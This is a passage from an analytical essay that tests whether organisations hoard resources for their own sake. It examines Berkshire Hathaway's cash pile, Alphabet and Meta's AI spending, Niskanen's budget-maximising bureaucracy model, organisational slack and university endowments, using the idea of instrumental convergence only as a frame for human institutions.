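Berkshire Hathaway owns insurers such as Geico, a railroad, utilities and many other businesses. Warren Buffett led it for decades before Greg Abel became chief executive in January 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *Berkshire’s cash pile hits $397.4 billion as profit more than doubles* that the company held a record $397.4 billion in cash and short-term government debt at the end of March 2026. Liverance (2026) reported in *Warren Buffett's Company Holds More Cash Than Stocks* that this had fallen to $377.4 billion by the end of September, still more than the $335.5 billion the company had in stocks.

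Some outlets give a lower figure for September. MarketWatch's *The biggest takeaway from Berkshire Hathaway's latest quarter* (2026) puts it at about $357 billion. The difference probably comes from how Berkshire accounts for US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. If Berkshire agrees to buy bills just before a quarter ends, it can record them as assets before it pays for them. For a few days, its total then includes both the bills and the cash it owes for them.

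Subtracting that debt gives a better idea of what Berkshire can spend. The University of Maryland's *Highlights of Berkshire Hathaway's Third Quarter Report* subtracts it from the September 2025 headline figure of $381.7 billion and gets $358 billion. A debt of about $20 billion would explain the gap in 2026.

Whether Berkshire seems to be hoarding more cash depends on the figure used. Its headline total rose by about $12 billion between June and September 2026. But EconoTimes' *Berkshire Hathaway Repurchased $9.6 Billion in Shares as Earnings Fell* (2026) reports that a narrower measure fell by 1.9% to $352.3 billion. This measure subtracts the money Berkshire owes for Treasury bills and leaves out cash in its railroad and utilities.

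Berkshire needs part of this money to pay insurance claims after a disaster, and regulators require insurers to hold reserves. Bates and colleagues left financial companies out of their study for this kind of reason, so we can't use their model to estimate how much of Berkshire's cash is excess.

Option value seems to explain much of the rest. In the first quarter of 2026, Berkshire sold $24.1 billion of shares and bought only about $16 billion. The Miami Herald's *Buffett's $400 billion war chest stays on the sidelines* reports that Abel and Buffett preferred government securities to buying stocks at current prices. Berkshire did spend money when it liked the price, buying back $4.5 billion of its own shares in the second quarter and $9.6 billion in the third. Funk (2026) says in *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock* that the buybacks probably stopped when the share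 price rose. Buying that starts and stops with the price is hard to explain as hoarding for its own sake or as an effort to get rid of excess cash.

It is much harder to say whether Berkshire needs all of its cash. Its buybacks in the first nine months of 2026 came to about $14.4 billion, less than 4% of the cash it held in September. MarketWatch calculates that the company could buy any one of the largest companies in the United States, except for 28, without borrowing. A reserve of this size is useful mainly for a very large takeover or a financial crisis, both of which are rare.

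Keeping the cash isn't very expensive, however. Treasury bills pay interest, so Berkshire loses only the extra return it could expect from its best alternative. That loss could be close to nothing if Abel and Buffett are right that shares are overpriced, or billions of dollars a year for shareholders if they are wrong. An outsider can't calculate the surplus without taking a view on share prices.

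Jensen's theory fits Berkshire less well than it fits the oil companies. Most of Buffett's fortune has long been in Berkshire shares, so if the company kept too much cash, he would bear a large part of the cost. Abel owns much less of the company, so this argument will be weaker in future.

### Alphabet and Meta's data centres

While Berkshire waited, two technology companies with a long record of large profits started to spend more cash than they generated. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, mostly for AI, which was 121% of the cash from its operations. Its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Meta had capital spending of $34.91 billion and negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes'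 *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* and *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (both 2026). Legal settlements also reduced Meta's free cash flow.

Both companies started spending heavily once a promising use for the money turned up, which at first looks like good evidence for option value. Managers who had kept the cash only for comfort would have ignored the opportunity.

But Alphabet's operations covered about four-fifths of its capital spending in the quarter, so it didn't pay for its data centres mainly from its hoard. It needed another $9.1 billion, and it raised $41.1 billion by selling shares and notes (a form of debt). It had already announced an $85 billion share sale in June, which *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes as the largest ever. Berkshire bought $10 billion of those shares, so its hoard helped to build Alphabet's data centres.

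A precautionary saver facing much bigger bills might raise more money than the immediate shortfall requires. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026, and that it has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. A company with larger commitments has more to lose if lenders and investors change their minds about funding it.

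The spending could also be the kind of empire building that Jensen described. Companies subtract all their capital spending when they report free cash flow, so Alphabet's figure is negative, but Jensen would subtract only the spending on worthwhile projects. If the data centres turn out to be bad investments, Alphabet had plenty of free cash flow in his sense, and its managers spent it on making the company bigger.

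Investors were nervous. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after it published these results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). But worries about search advertising also contributed, and one day's trading doesn't show whether an investment will pay off. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, which suggests real demand for the computing power. At Meta, shareholders couldn't easily stop the spending because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes.

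The spending shows that these companies don't value cash above everything else, which is some evidence against goal displacement. But it doesn't show that they have stopped gathering resources. Data centres supply computing power, which Omohundro's chess robot also wanted, so a company that spends its cash on them is exchanging one all-purpose resource for another. Data centres are less flexible than cash, though, and a company that cared only about keeping its options open would be reluctant to commit itself past 2031.

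### Evidence that would separate the three explanations

Insurance would be the best explanation if companies' cash reserves changed with the risks they faced while everything else stayed the same. For example, if one of two similar banks failed, companies that relied on it for credit should save more than the other bank's customers until they find a new lender. They should also use their savings to cover losses, as the companies in the study by Opler and colleagues seem to have done.

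If companies hold cash abroad for tax reasons, it should collect in low-tax subsidiaries and leave when the tax advantage disappears, even if the company's risks stay the same. The events of 2018 fit this well, but a good study would follow individual multinationals and compare them with companies that had no foreign business, because the cut in the main tax rate affected both groups. Any money that a multinational brought home and then kept would need another explanation.

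Researchers could test for managerial advantage by studying what firms do when their managers become harder to remove, for example after a state law makes hostile takeovers more difficult. They would need to track acquisitions and payments to shareholders as well as cash. If cash holdings stayed the same while bad acquisitions became more common, managers would be serving themselves in a way that no measure of excess cash could detect.

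Berkshire may provide a small test, because Buffett also gave up the chairmanship in September 2026. If the cash reflects one man's caution, it should gradually shrink under Abel, even if share prices stay high. If it reflects high share prices, Abel should keep it until they fall and then spend a lot of it quickly. A few quarters are not enough to tell, especially as Buffett was still chairman for most of them. The next market crash will probably be the best test, because a reserve that Abel leaves untouched when shares are cheap would be very hard to explain as an option.

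## Budget growth in government agencies and slack in organisations

Most government agencies can't build up cash as Berkshire does. They get an annual budget and usually lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year, so an official who wants more resources has to ask for a larger budget or more staff. Agencies also exist for purposes other than making money, so if the people who run navies, food inspections and pension offices all try to enlarge them by default, that would be better evidence for Goal Pursuit than companies' cash is.

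### Parkinson's count of officials

In 1914 the British navy had 62 of its largest warships in commission, and the Admiralty, the department that ran it, had 2,000 officials. By 1928 there were 20 such ships and 3,569 officials. In *Parkinson's Law*, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) used these figures to argue, only half seriously, that the number of officials grows at much the same rate whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears.

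His explanation starts with an official, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, share the work with an equal or ask for subordinates. An equal would compete with A for the next promotion. A single subordinate would soon become a rival too, so A asks for two, who keep each other in order. When they also feel overworked, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what A once did alone. They are all busy because they pass drafts of each letter to one another. A stays late to correct the final version, which ends up the same as what A would have written without them.

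A's request for subordinates fits instrumental convergence fairly well, since status and a clear path to promotion would be useful to A in any department. The drafts don't fit it, because nobody in the story wants them. But they make the office look as though it needs seven people, so an agency can grow partly by accident.

Parkinson's statistics are less convincing than his story. He put the Admiralty's growth at 5.6% a year by dividing the total percentage increase by the 14 years it covered, but the compound rate was about 4.2%. He also found a similar rate at the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, but only by leaving out the years from 1939 to 1947, when the staff grew by about 12% a year. It is also unclear whether the Colonial Office had less to do as the empire shrank, because preparing a colony for self-government takes a lot of administration.

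Staff numbers can also fall. When an MP asked about Parkinson's law in December 1955, the Chancellor, R. A. Butler, replied that the British non-industrial civil service had shrunk by some 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955). Officials may have wanted to expand throughout those years, but ministers wanted fewer of them and prevailed.

### Niskanen's model of a budget-maximising agency

The economist William Niskanen turned the idea that officials want growth into a mathematical model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and developed it further in a 1971 book. He assumed that officials try to get the largest total budget they can. In reasoning close to Bostrom's, he contended that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, as does the ability to change things. Even an official who cares little about money and wants to serve the public should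 therefore want a bigger budget.

Niskanen added that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their agencies' budgets. This may be a selection effect, because someone who runs a small agency well is less likely to become distinguished.

In the model, the agency offers the legislature a whole year's output for a single sum, take it or leave it. The legislature can't buy the output anywhere else and doesn't know what it costs to produce. It accepts any offer where it values the output at least as much as the sum it pays.

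Suppose that Q units of output have these total benefits and costs:

benefit = 100Q − Q²

cost = 60Q

One more unit is worth about 100 − 2Q, so each unit is worth less than the one before. Output is efficient when an extra unit is worth its cost of 60, which happens when 100 − 2Q = 60, or Q = 20. The total benefit is then 1,600 and the total cost is 1,200, so the public gains 400.

An agency that wants the largest budget won't stop at the efficient amount. It can ask for a budget equal to the full benefit, 100Q − Q², which keeps rising until Q reaches 50. But the budget must also cover the cost of delivering what the agency promises, and it does so only up to Q = 40. At that output, twice the efficient amount, the benefit and the cost are both 2,400, so the public gains nothing. The fortieth unit costs 60 and is worth about 20, and the losses on the last twenty units exactly cancel the gains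 on the first twenty.

This agency produces too many units, but an auditor would find no waste because each unit costs as little as possible.

If each unit costs 40 instead of 60, the efficient output is 30. At double that output, 60, benefit and cost are equal again, this time at 2,400. But the agency can get a bigger budget by producing less. With an output of 50, it can ask for 2,500, while its costs are only 2,000. Niskanen calls the other 500 "fat". He points out that an agency in this position has no incentive to reveal how cheaply it could work, or even to find out.

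Niskanen also predicted which agencies would try to cut costs. In the example with a cost of 60, cutting the cost of each unit by 2 would let the agency expand from 40 units to 42, so its officials have a reason to look for savings. Officials in an agency that already has more money than its output requires gain nothing from saving more. He expected new agencies to be thrifty, and older agencies or those facing a rapid rise in demand to be wasteful.

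Suppliers also have an interest in the agency's size. In an example where costs rise with output, Niskanen calculated that an agency would produce two-thirds more than a competitive industry, and that its suppliers would gain nearly three times as much as they would from supplying that industry. He therefore expected suppliers to help the agency increase demand.

### Total budget or discretionary budget

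The size of a budget may be a poor measure of what it is worth to the person who runs it. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman imagines two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and doesn't have to do anything, and most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman concludes that officials should care about the surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of producing the output they have promised.

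In a reassessment a few years after his book, Niskanen named the critics who had most changed his mind, among them Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, who had written about managers' discretion. He later assumed that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the difference between an agency's total budget and the minimum cost of producing its output. Niskanen (1996) described the general approach of his book as clearly incomplete.

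The change makes a big difference to the example. When each unit costs 60, the discretionary budget is

(100Q − Q²) − 60Q = 40Q − Q²

This is largest at Q = 20, the efficient output. Officials who want money they can use freely will produce as much as the public would choose, charge 1,600 for it and keep 400 of that for other purposes.

| Cost per unit | What officials maximise | Output | Budget | Lowest possible cost | Discretionary budget |
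|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Total budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 60 | Discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 40 | Total budget | 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 40 | Discretionary budget | 30 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 900 |

The public gains nothing in any of these cases, but the agencies look very different from outside. An official who pursues discretionary money runs a smaller agency with more slack. Pursuing discretionary money is closer to instrumental convergence, because Bernie's money would help with almost any plan, while Abe can only post his $9.9 million of paper.

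Both versions give the agency a lot of bargaining power. If legislators knew that each unit cost 60, they could order 20 units, pay 1,200 and ignore the agency's wish for more. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, modelled the bargains an agency and a legislature might strike and showed that budget-maximising officials don't necessarily produce too much. In their model, the growth of government depends mainly on the legislature. A large agency is therefore weak evidence that its officials wanted it to be large.

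### Whether officials want larger budgets

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected appraisals of Niskanen's theory and evidence about it, twenty years after his book. One chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), cites a 1977 study by Thomas Borcherding that tried to explain the growth of government by changes in income, wealth and population. Borcherding concluded that greater public demand could account for only about half of the growth. Ambitious officials might account for some of the rest, but so might anything else the study didn't measure, such as lobbying by the people who receive the money.

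Pay gives a more direct test because it is first on Niskanen's list of things that rise with the budget. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries in a random sample of white-collar federal employees. Civil service rules protect most federal employees from changes in their agency's budget. This removes one of the main selfish reasons for wanting growth, though power and reputation remain.

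In 1996 and 1997, Julie Dolan surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, who hold the top career jobs in the US government, and compared their views on spending with the public's (Dolan 2002, *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*). According to Government Executive (2002), 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. The executives favoured more spending than the public did on only two of the survey's 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid.

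The public is an odd standard of comparison, as Dolan partly recognised. People tend to call the government wasteful while asking for more of nearly everything, and the executives knew much more than they did about what it already spent. An official could want less spending than the average voter and still want more than Congress was willing to approve.

Dolan's comparison between programmes is more useful. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, which their own department handled, and thought public schools deserved more. An official who wanted resources for their own sake should favour the programmes he controls. However, he risks nothing by telling a researcher that his department has enough money, and he might still ask for an increase when the budget is due. A better test would compare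 what officials tell researchers in confidence with the budgets they request.

*The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, a 1995 study by Dollery and Hamburger, looked at what happened to agencies rather than at what officials wanted. It compared all agencies in the Australian federal budget sector in 1982–83 and 1991–92. If Niskanen was right, most should have grown. Among agencies that existed in both years, average staff barely changed, from 1,955 to 1,964. When the ten largest and the ten smallest are left out, the average rose 17%, from 317 to 371, which looks more like support for Niskanen.

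Total staff, including those in agencies that were created or abolished, fell from 248,138 to 230,030 over the same period. Most of the fall occurred because the government moved aviation and defence supply work to government-owned corporations outside the budget. Even allowing for that, the bureaucracy as a whole didn't grow. Of the 142 agencies at the start, 46 had disappeared by the end, and the government had created 67 new ones. A study of only the mid-sized agencies that survived would have missed both the fall in total staff and the turnover of agencies.

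Staffing also changed in ways a centre-left government might have chosen. Agencies that taxed, regulated or paid out benefits gained about 13,000 people, while defence lost staff. Dollery and Hamburger concluded that theories of self-interested officials overstate what officials can get. There had been some slack, though, since the corporations that took over the aviation and defence supply work did it with 43% fewer people.

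Burke (2006) writes in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* that most empirical tests have shown Niskanen's model to have limited validity. That seems right about the claim that officials maximise budgets, but it doesn't follow that officials are indifferent to the size of their budgets. Most of the evidence concerns whether agencies grow or whether officials benefit from growth, and an official could want a moderately larger budget, for good or bad reasons, without getting it.

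### Why senior officials may prefer a smaller agency

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to refute economic theories of self-interested officials but ended up developing one himself. In his theory, a senior official who spends months fighting for a bigger budget does the work and takes the criticism, while everyone in the agency shares the benefit. Most of that benefit goes to junior staff, through new posts and better chances of promotion.

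Officials also benefit more from growth in some budgets than in others. Suppose a benefits agency has a budget of 100, of which it spends 5 on its own staff and buildings and pays out 95 to pensioners. Dunleavy calls the 5 the core budget and the 100 the programme budget. Raising pensions by a tenth would add 9.5 to the programme budget and attract a lot of political attention, but it wouldn't improve the officials' own offices. Dunleavy therefore expected officials to push for growth mainly where the core budget makes up most of the total, as in an agency that inspects factories.

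Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials most want interesting work in a small team close to ministers. They may be happy to hand over thousands of clerks to another organisation if they can keep advising on policy. He called this "bureau-shaping", and it would explain why officials sometimes go along with cuts they would resist if Niskanen's theory were right.

The Australian figures don't support the details. Dollery and Hamburger found no correlation between the core budget's share of an agency's total budget and the growth of its staff. Only 15 of the 67 new agencies clearly resulted from separating policy work from service delivery.

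In 1988 the British government began moving the running of many services out of the main departments and into "Next Steps" agencies, which looks like the sort of reform Dunleavy's officials would want. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested this using interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They concluded that politicians played the main part in creating the agencies. Some of the civil servants enjoyed management, and the most senior ones had to do more of it after the reform. Officials may not remember or admit their real motives, but it is hard to see why they would have designed a reform that gave them more of the management work they supposedly disliked.

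Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, presents the theory as one in which officials' behaviour varies with the structure of their agencies. Some top officials may produce too much, as in defence, while others may let queues form or cut too deeply, as in welfare. This is more plausible than a universal wish for growth, but predicting what officials do then requires knowing more about them.

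A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that access to ministers is also a resource. An official who gives up 5,000 clerks for a place in the minister's meetings may have gained power even though the agency shrank. This reply is somewhat plausible because influence over policy helps with many different aims. But if growing and shrinking both count as seeking power, no change in an agency's budget could count as evidence against the thesis. The defender would need separate evidence that officials value access for what it lets them do, and not because they find the meetings interesting.

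### How rules decide what form a surplus takes

The public body in the earlier example, which needs 500 in one year out of ten, can protect itself only by carrying money over from one year to the next, which many agencies are not allowed to do. Their officials still don't know in the spring what they will need by the end of the summer, so careful officials hold some money back. If nothing goes wrong, the agency reaches the last weeks of the year with a reserve that is about to expire.

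Suppose an agency has 10 left near the end of the year, and the best project it can still arrange in time is worth 7. Next year the same 10 could pay for something worth 14. The agency would wait if it could keep the money, but if it can't, a project worth 7 is better for it than handing back 10 and getting nothing. The legislature might also take the returned money as a sign that the agency needs less next time.

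Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for this rush in the US government's purchases. Spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up nearly 9% of the annual total. Large information technology projects that began in that week had between 2.2 and 5.6 times the odds of a lower official quality rating. The expiry date seems to have made the money less useful, whether because haste spoiled good projects or because agencies had only bad ones left by September.

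The Department of Justice has special permission to carry over some unspent money for later technology projects. Its year-end rush in technology spending was smaller, and its projects showed no sign of the same drop in quality. The comparison rests on one department with few large projects, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that officials will save for something better when the rules let them.

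Idle money alone is a misleading sign of hoarding. Agencies whose funds expire end the year with nothing in reserve, although their officials were saving in July, while the Department of Justice looks like a hoarder because it may keep what it saves. Congress created this difference, and it doesn't reflect the officials' goals. Where money expires, an agency can keep a surplus only by converting it into something such as equipment, long contracts or extra staff.

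### Slack that nobody planned

Organisational slack is the staff, money or time that an organisation has beyond what its current output requires. Slack differs from surplus beyond need, because spare capacity can be worth its cost. A fire brigade with nothing to do on a quiet night has a lot of slack, but it may have no more capacity than it needs.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March gave the standard account of where slack comes from. They regarded a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom has to get enough out of it to stay. Slack is whatever the company pays them beyond that. Suppose an engineer would stay for £50,000 a year but gets £55,000, because neither side knows exactly how little would be enough. The extra £5,000 is slack. Slack also includes dividends higher than shareholders insist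 on, and the growth of a department in a good year because nobody objected.

In hard times, people discover that they will accept less than they have been getting. A company can freeze its engineers' pay, cut the travel budget and leave posts unfilled, and still get through the year without losing anyone it needs. Slack then serves as a precautionary reserve, but Cyert and March denied that anyone creates it for that purpose. In their account, it is left over from many separate bargains in which nobody pushed quite as hard as they could have.

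Slack is awkward for both sides of the argument about convergence. It is useful, it appears in organisations with all sorts of aims, and it shrinks in bad years just as a planned reserve would. By the tests set out earlier, it could easily pass for a resource that the organisation sought as a means to its goals. Telling the two apart would require looking at how the slack arose. Someone who wants a reserve argues for it at budget meetings and resists spending it on pay, whereas the slack that Cyert and March describe has already gone to whoever bargained well.

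In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati studied 264 departments of two multinational companies. Slack is difficult to measure from accounts, so they asked managers how badly their department's work would suffer over the next year if it lost 10% of its people's time, or 10% of its budget. They counted a department as having a lot of slack if its manager expected little harm. They found an inverted U, in which innovation was highest in departments with moderate slack and lower in those with very little or a great deal.

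They explained this by two opposing effects. Slack lets people try ideas that may not work, but it also makes people less strict about stopping the bad ones. A simple formula gives the same shape. Let s be the amount of slack on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the number of projects is proportional to s and the share that is well managed is 1 − s. The number of well-managed projects is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is zero at both ends and highest at s = 1/2. The real peak could be anywhere, and the study gives no evidence that it is at 1/2.

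The evidence is limited because managers were judging their own departments, and because a successful department may be given extra staff as a result of innovating, rather than innovate because it has extra staff. But if the curve is roughly right, too much slack reduces innovation instead of just going unused. An organisation that sought resources only to develop new products would therefore stop near the top of the curve, and one that kept accumulating them well beyond that point would have some other motive or none.

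### The US federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 a new US administration set out to shrink the federal workforce, an unusually hard test of agencies' bargaining power. By January 2026 federal employment was about 11% below its October 2024 level, a loss of more than 300,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If agencies could hold legislators to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they should not have lost so many people so quickly.

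The foreign aid agency, USAID, fared worst. The administration froze most of its spending, dismissed most of its staff and moved what was left into the State Department by July 2025. In Niskanen's model, an agency has power over its funder because the funder would rather pay too much than lose the agency's services. USAID lacked this power because the president was willing to lose them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most publicly funded medical research in the United States, did better than USAID. It lost staff and the administration cancelled many of its grants, but when the president proposed cutting its budget by about 40%, Congress refused and in early 2026 gave it slightly more than before. Most of its money goes to universities and hospitals across the country, so they had a strong incentive to lobby for it, as Niskanen expected of an agency's suppliers. USAID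 also had American suppliers, including farmers and contractors, but the people it served lived abroad and couldn't vote. Medical research is also popular with voters, so the comparison doesn't show that lobbying saved the NIH's budget.

The cuts reduced staff much more than spending. Total federal spending rose in the 2025 financial year, largely because pensions, health care and interest on the national debt cost more. The Social Security Administration lost thousands of employees while its benefit payments kept growing. In Dunleavy's terms, the pressure was on its core budget, not its programme budget. Officials would surely have preferred the reverse, since the core budget pays for their colleagues and offices.

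The cuts are better evidence of officials' power than of their goals, since officials may want a budget they cannot protect. The way many employees left does bear on goals. Around 150,000 federal employees accepted an offer to stop working, stay on the payroll for several months and then leave. Many feared they would otherwise lose their jobs with less notice, so the choice was hardly free. But each of them accepted months of pay for themselves and left the agency smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agency as a single agent trying to grow.

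## Endowments, charities and fortunes that outgrow their purpose

If people who gather money for a purpose sometimes lose sight of that purpose, universities, charities and private fortunes are good places to look for examples, because money can build up in them for a long time. A government agency usually loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year, but a university can keep its savings for centuries and has no shareholders who might ask for them back. A rich person doesn't need anybody's permission to save.

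### Aristotle and Mill on money as an end

In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that a household needs only a limited amount of wealth, just as any craft needs only limited tools. A doctor wants the patient to be as healthy as possible, but wants only as much medicine as that requires. People who trade for money recognise no such limit. As a warning, Aristotle cites Midas, who had nothing to eat because everything he touched turned to gold.

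Part of his explanation is that these people care about living but not about living well. Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. But such a person still treats money as a means. If his desires really are endless, he has a use for endless money, and his mistake is in what he wants.

John Stuart Mill describes a different change in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*. He says money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Over time, they associate it so closely with getting what they want that many come to want money itself. That desire can keep growing while their desire for the things money could buy fades. Mill thinks the same happens with power and fame, whose greatest natural attraction is how much they help us get other things we want.

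If Mill is right, goal displacement results partly from the usefulness of resources that Bostrom and Omohundro describe, because people grow attached to whatever has helped them with many things. The test for it is still whether they give up the money once they no longer have a use for it.

### Hansmann's question about universities

In 1988 Harvard's endowment was $4.2 billion and Yale's was $2.1 billion. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, points out that this is odd. Private universities in Japan and large companies borrow to pay for much of what they own. When an American university adds money to its endowment, it has less to spend on research and its current students.

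The usual defence is fairness between generations, since spending the endowment today would leave less for future students. But if the economy keeps growing, future students will be richer than present ones, so saving for them takes from the poorer group to give to the richer. Saving could still be worthwhile if the money grew fast enough. Endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation over the previous sixty years, while American income per person had grown by about 2% a year. Hansmann replies that this is an argument about efficiency, not fairness, and that a university expecting more gifts in future has less reason to save the ones it receives now.

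Insurance is a better reason for a university to hold a large endowment. If its income falls, a university can't sell shares, its buildings make poor security for a loan, and it can't easily dismiss professors with tenure. Hansmann calculates that Yale's endowment in 1986 could have replaced all its federal funding for about twenty years.

Yale had a chance to use its endowment as insurance in the 1970s, when energy costs jumped and government support stopped growing. Its budget, which had risen for two decades, stayed flat after inflation. But the university withdrew an average of only 2.2% of the endowment a year from 1971 to 1980, after subtracting new additions, down from 3.4% a year in the boom of 1967 to 1970. The stock market was also falling, as Hansmann acknowledges, and the endowment lost almost half its real value between 1969 and 1982, so this was a bad time to sell. Still, an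 endowment is not very good insurance if its managers won't draw more from it when costs rise and markets fall at the same time.

Yale's spending formula also protected the endowment at the expense of teaching and research. Each year the university spent 70% of what it had spent the year before, plus 30% of 4.5% of the endowment's current value. When the market fell, spending on teaching and research had to fall too.

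Hansmann also considers whether universities save to protect their independence. Harvard and Yale began building large endowments in the nineteenth century, after they lost funding from state legislatures that disliked their religious views. If independence were still the reason, universities should have saved more as they came to depend on federal money. But Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget in the three decades after the Second World War.

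The remaining possible explanation is the trustees. They often come from business, so they know more about investments than about teaching, and the size of an endowment is much easier to measure than the quality of a philosophy department. Hansmann suspects that some trustees treat a growing endowment as the goal and academic work as a constraint on it. His main evidence is that universities seldom compare what they earn on securities with what they would gain by repairing their own buildings. This is suggestive, but people can neglect a difficult calculation without having changed their goals. Hansmann doesn't conclude that endowments are too large.

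Donors restrict how trustees can spend much of the money. In 1985, only about a third of the average university's endowment was free of donor restrictions. Many donors want a permanent memorial, so what looks like hoarding by a university may reflect the wishes of its dead donors.

Harvard's dispute with the federal government in 2025 was a new test of Hansmann's question. In April the government threatened and then froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding, and the university borrowed $750 million. In May it committed $250 million of its own money to research. Its endowment was worth about $53 billion, though donors had restricted most of it. The endowment helped Harvard borrow without being spent, because lenders charge rich universities less. Harvard also took the government to court, which a university without savings might not have dared to do. Someone who looked only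 at withdrawals could easily miss both of these uses.

### Do universities protect the endowment first?

*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) tested whether universities hoard by studying what they did after gains and losses. The figures here come from the 2012 revision of an earlier version (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010), which covers about 200 American universities that award doctorates.

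Most of these universities set their payouts by formula. Suppose an endowment was worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million at the start of three successive years, and the university pays out 5% of the average. It should pay $4.5 million in the third year. If the market crashes during that year, the payment shouldn't change, since the formula uses only past values. A university that treated its endowment as insurance might even pay out more.

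Universities did the opposite, paying out about 8% less than otherwise expected in the year of a 10% loss, or about 11% less when the researchers compared universities of the same type in the same state and year. Gains of the same size had much less effect. The researchers knew the exact payout formula for 69 universities. When these had an investment loss equal to a tenth of their annual budget, they paid out about half a percentage point less of the endowment than their formulas implied, a large cut given that a typical payout is about 5%.

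An investment loss equal to a tenth of a university's budget led to about 3% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors that year, compared with similar universities, and a further 6% fewer the next year. Brown and colleagues found no such effect on the number of administrators.

They also found that the cuts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. This looks more like a president's reluctance to leave behind a smaller endowment than he inherited than a general love of money. Some presidents' pay depends partly on the size of the endowment, and a shrinking one may hurt their chances of a better job. If these incentives explain the cuts, the endowment is still a means, but to the president's ends instead of the university's.

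Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, dispute the result, objecting that Brown and colleagues count any positive return as good news, even an expected one. Under that method, a university whose money always earned 3% would be recorded as having a good surprise every year. The bad surprises come almost entirely from the crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09, so the method compares extreme losses with mostly ordinary gains.

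Their own method predicts each endowment's value from its value in the two previous years and counts only the difference between the actual and predicted values as unexpected. Across more than 700 institutions, they found that an unexpected change of 10% had no clear effect on payouts that year but changed the next year's payouts by about 13% in the same direction, whether it was a gain or a loss. When they applied the measure used by Brown and colleagues to this larger sample, the difference between the effects of gains and losses was no longer statistically significant.

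This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't settle the matter. The 13% estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference between gains and losses. Rosen and Sappington also included many small colleges, and they didn't test whether presidents behave differently near the endowment value they inherited. Most universities probably follow their formulas most of the time, but it's still unclear whether some presidents protect a personal benchmark at the expense of their professors.

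### What colleges buy with a larger endowment

The dispute over payouts concerns a few bad years, but over longer periods richer colleges spend more. In *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, Bulman (2025) estimated the effect of extra wealth at 201 private American institutions between 2003 and 2023, using differences in investment returns between similar colleges. The colleges kept nearly all of their returns at first and spent more in later years. Doubling an endowment raised spending on core activities by 23%, or about $15,000 per student.

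The colleges spent the extra money on things like instruction, student services and administration, but it didn't lead them to teach more undergraduates. Financial aid became somewhat more generous, but higher list prices largely offset this. The colleges also became harder to get into and moved up in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, and the average SAT score of new students rose by 35 points.

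So the endowments have a use, which is to help colleges compete for prestige, though the colleges' mission statements emphasise a different one. A college that wants to be more prestigious than its rivals can't have enough money while they are getting richer too. From outside, this looks like accumulation for its own sake, and it may waste just as much, but the college still has a purpose for the money.

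How universities respond to a tax on endowment income may help show how much they value their savings. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals to raise the tax from 1.4% to 21% at some institutions. Congress settled on a top rate of 8%. If an endowment earns 7% a year, the increase from 1.4% to 8% costs the university an extra 0.46% of the endowment annually. A university that was holding just enough should respond by holding a little less. One that didn't respond at all might be attached to the money, or it might be so far short of the endowment it wants that the extra tax makes no difference.

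### Charities with more than their risks explain

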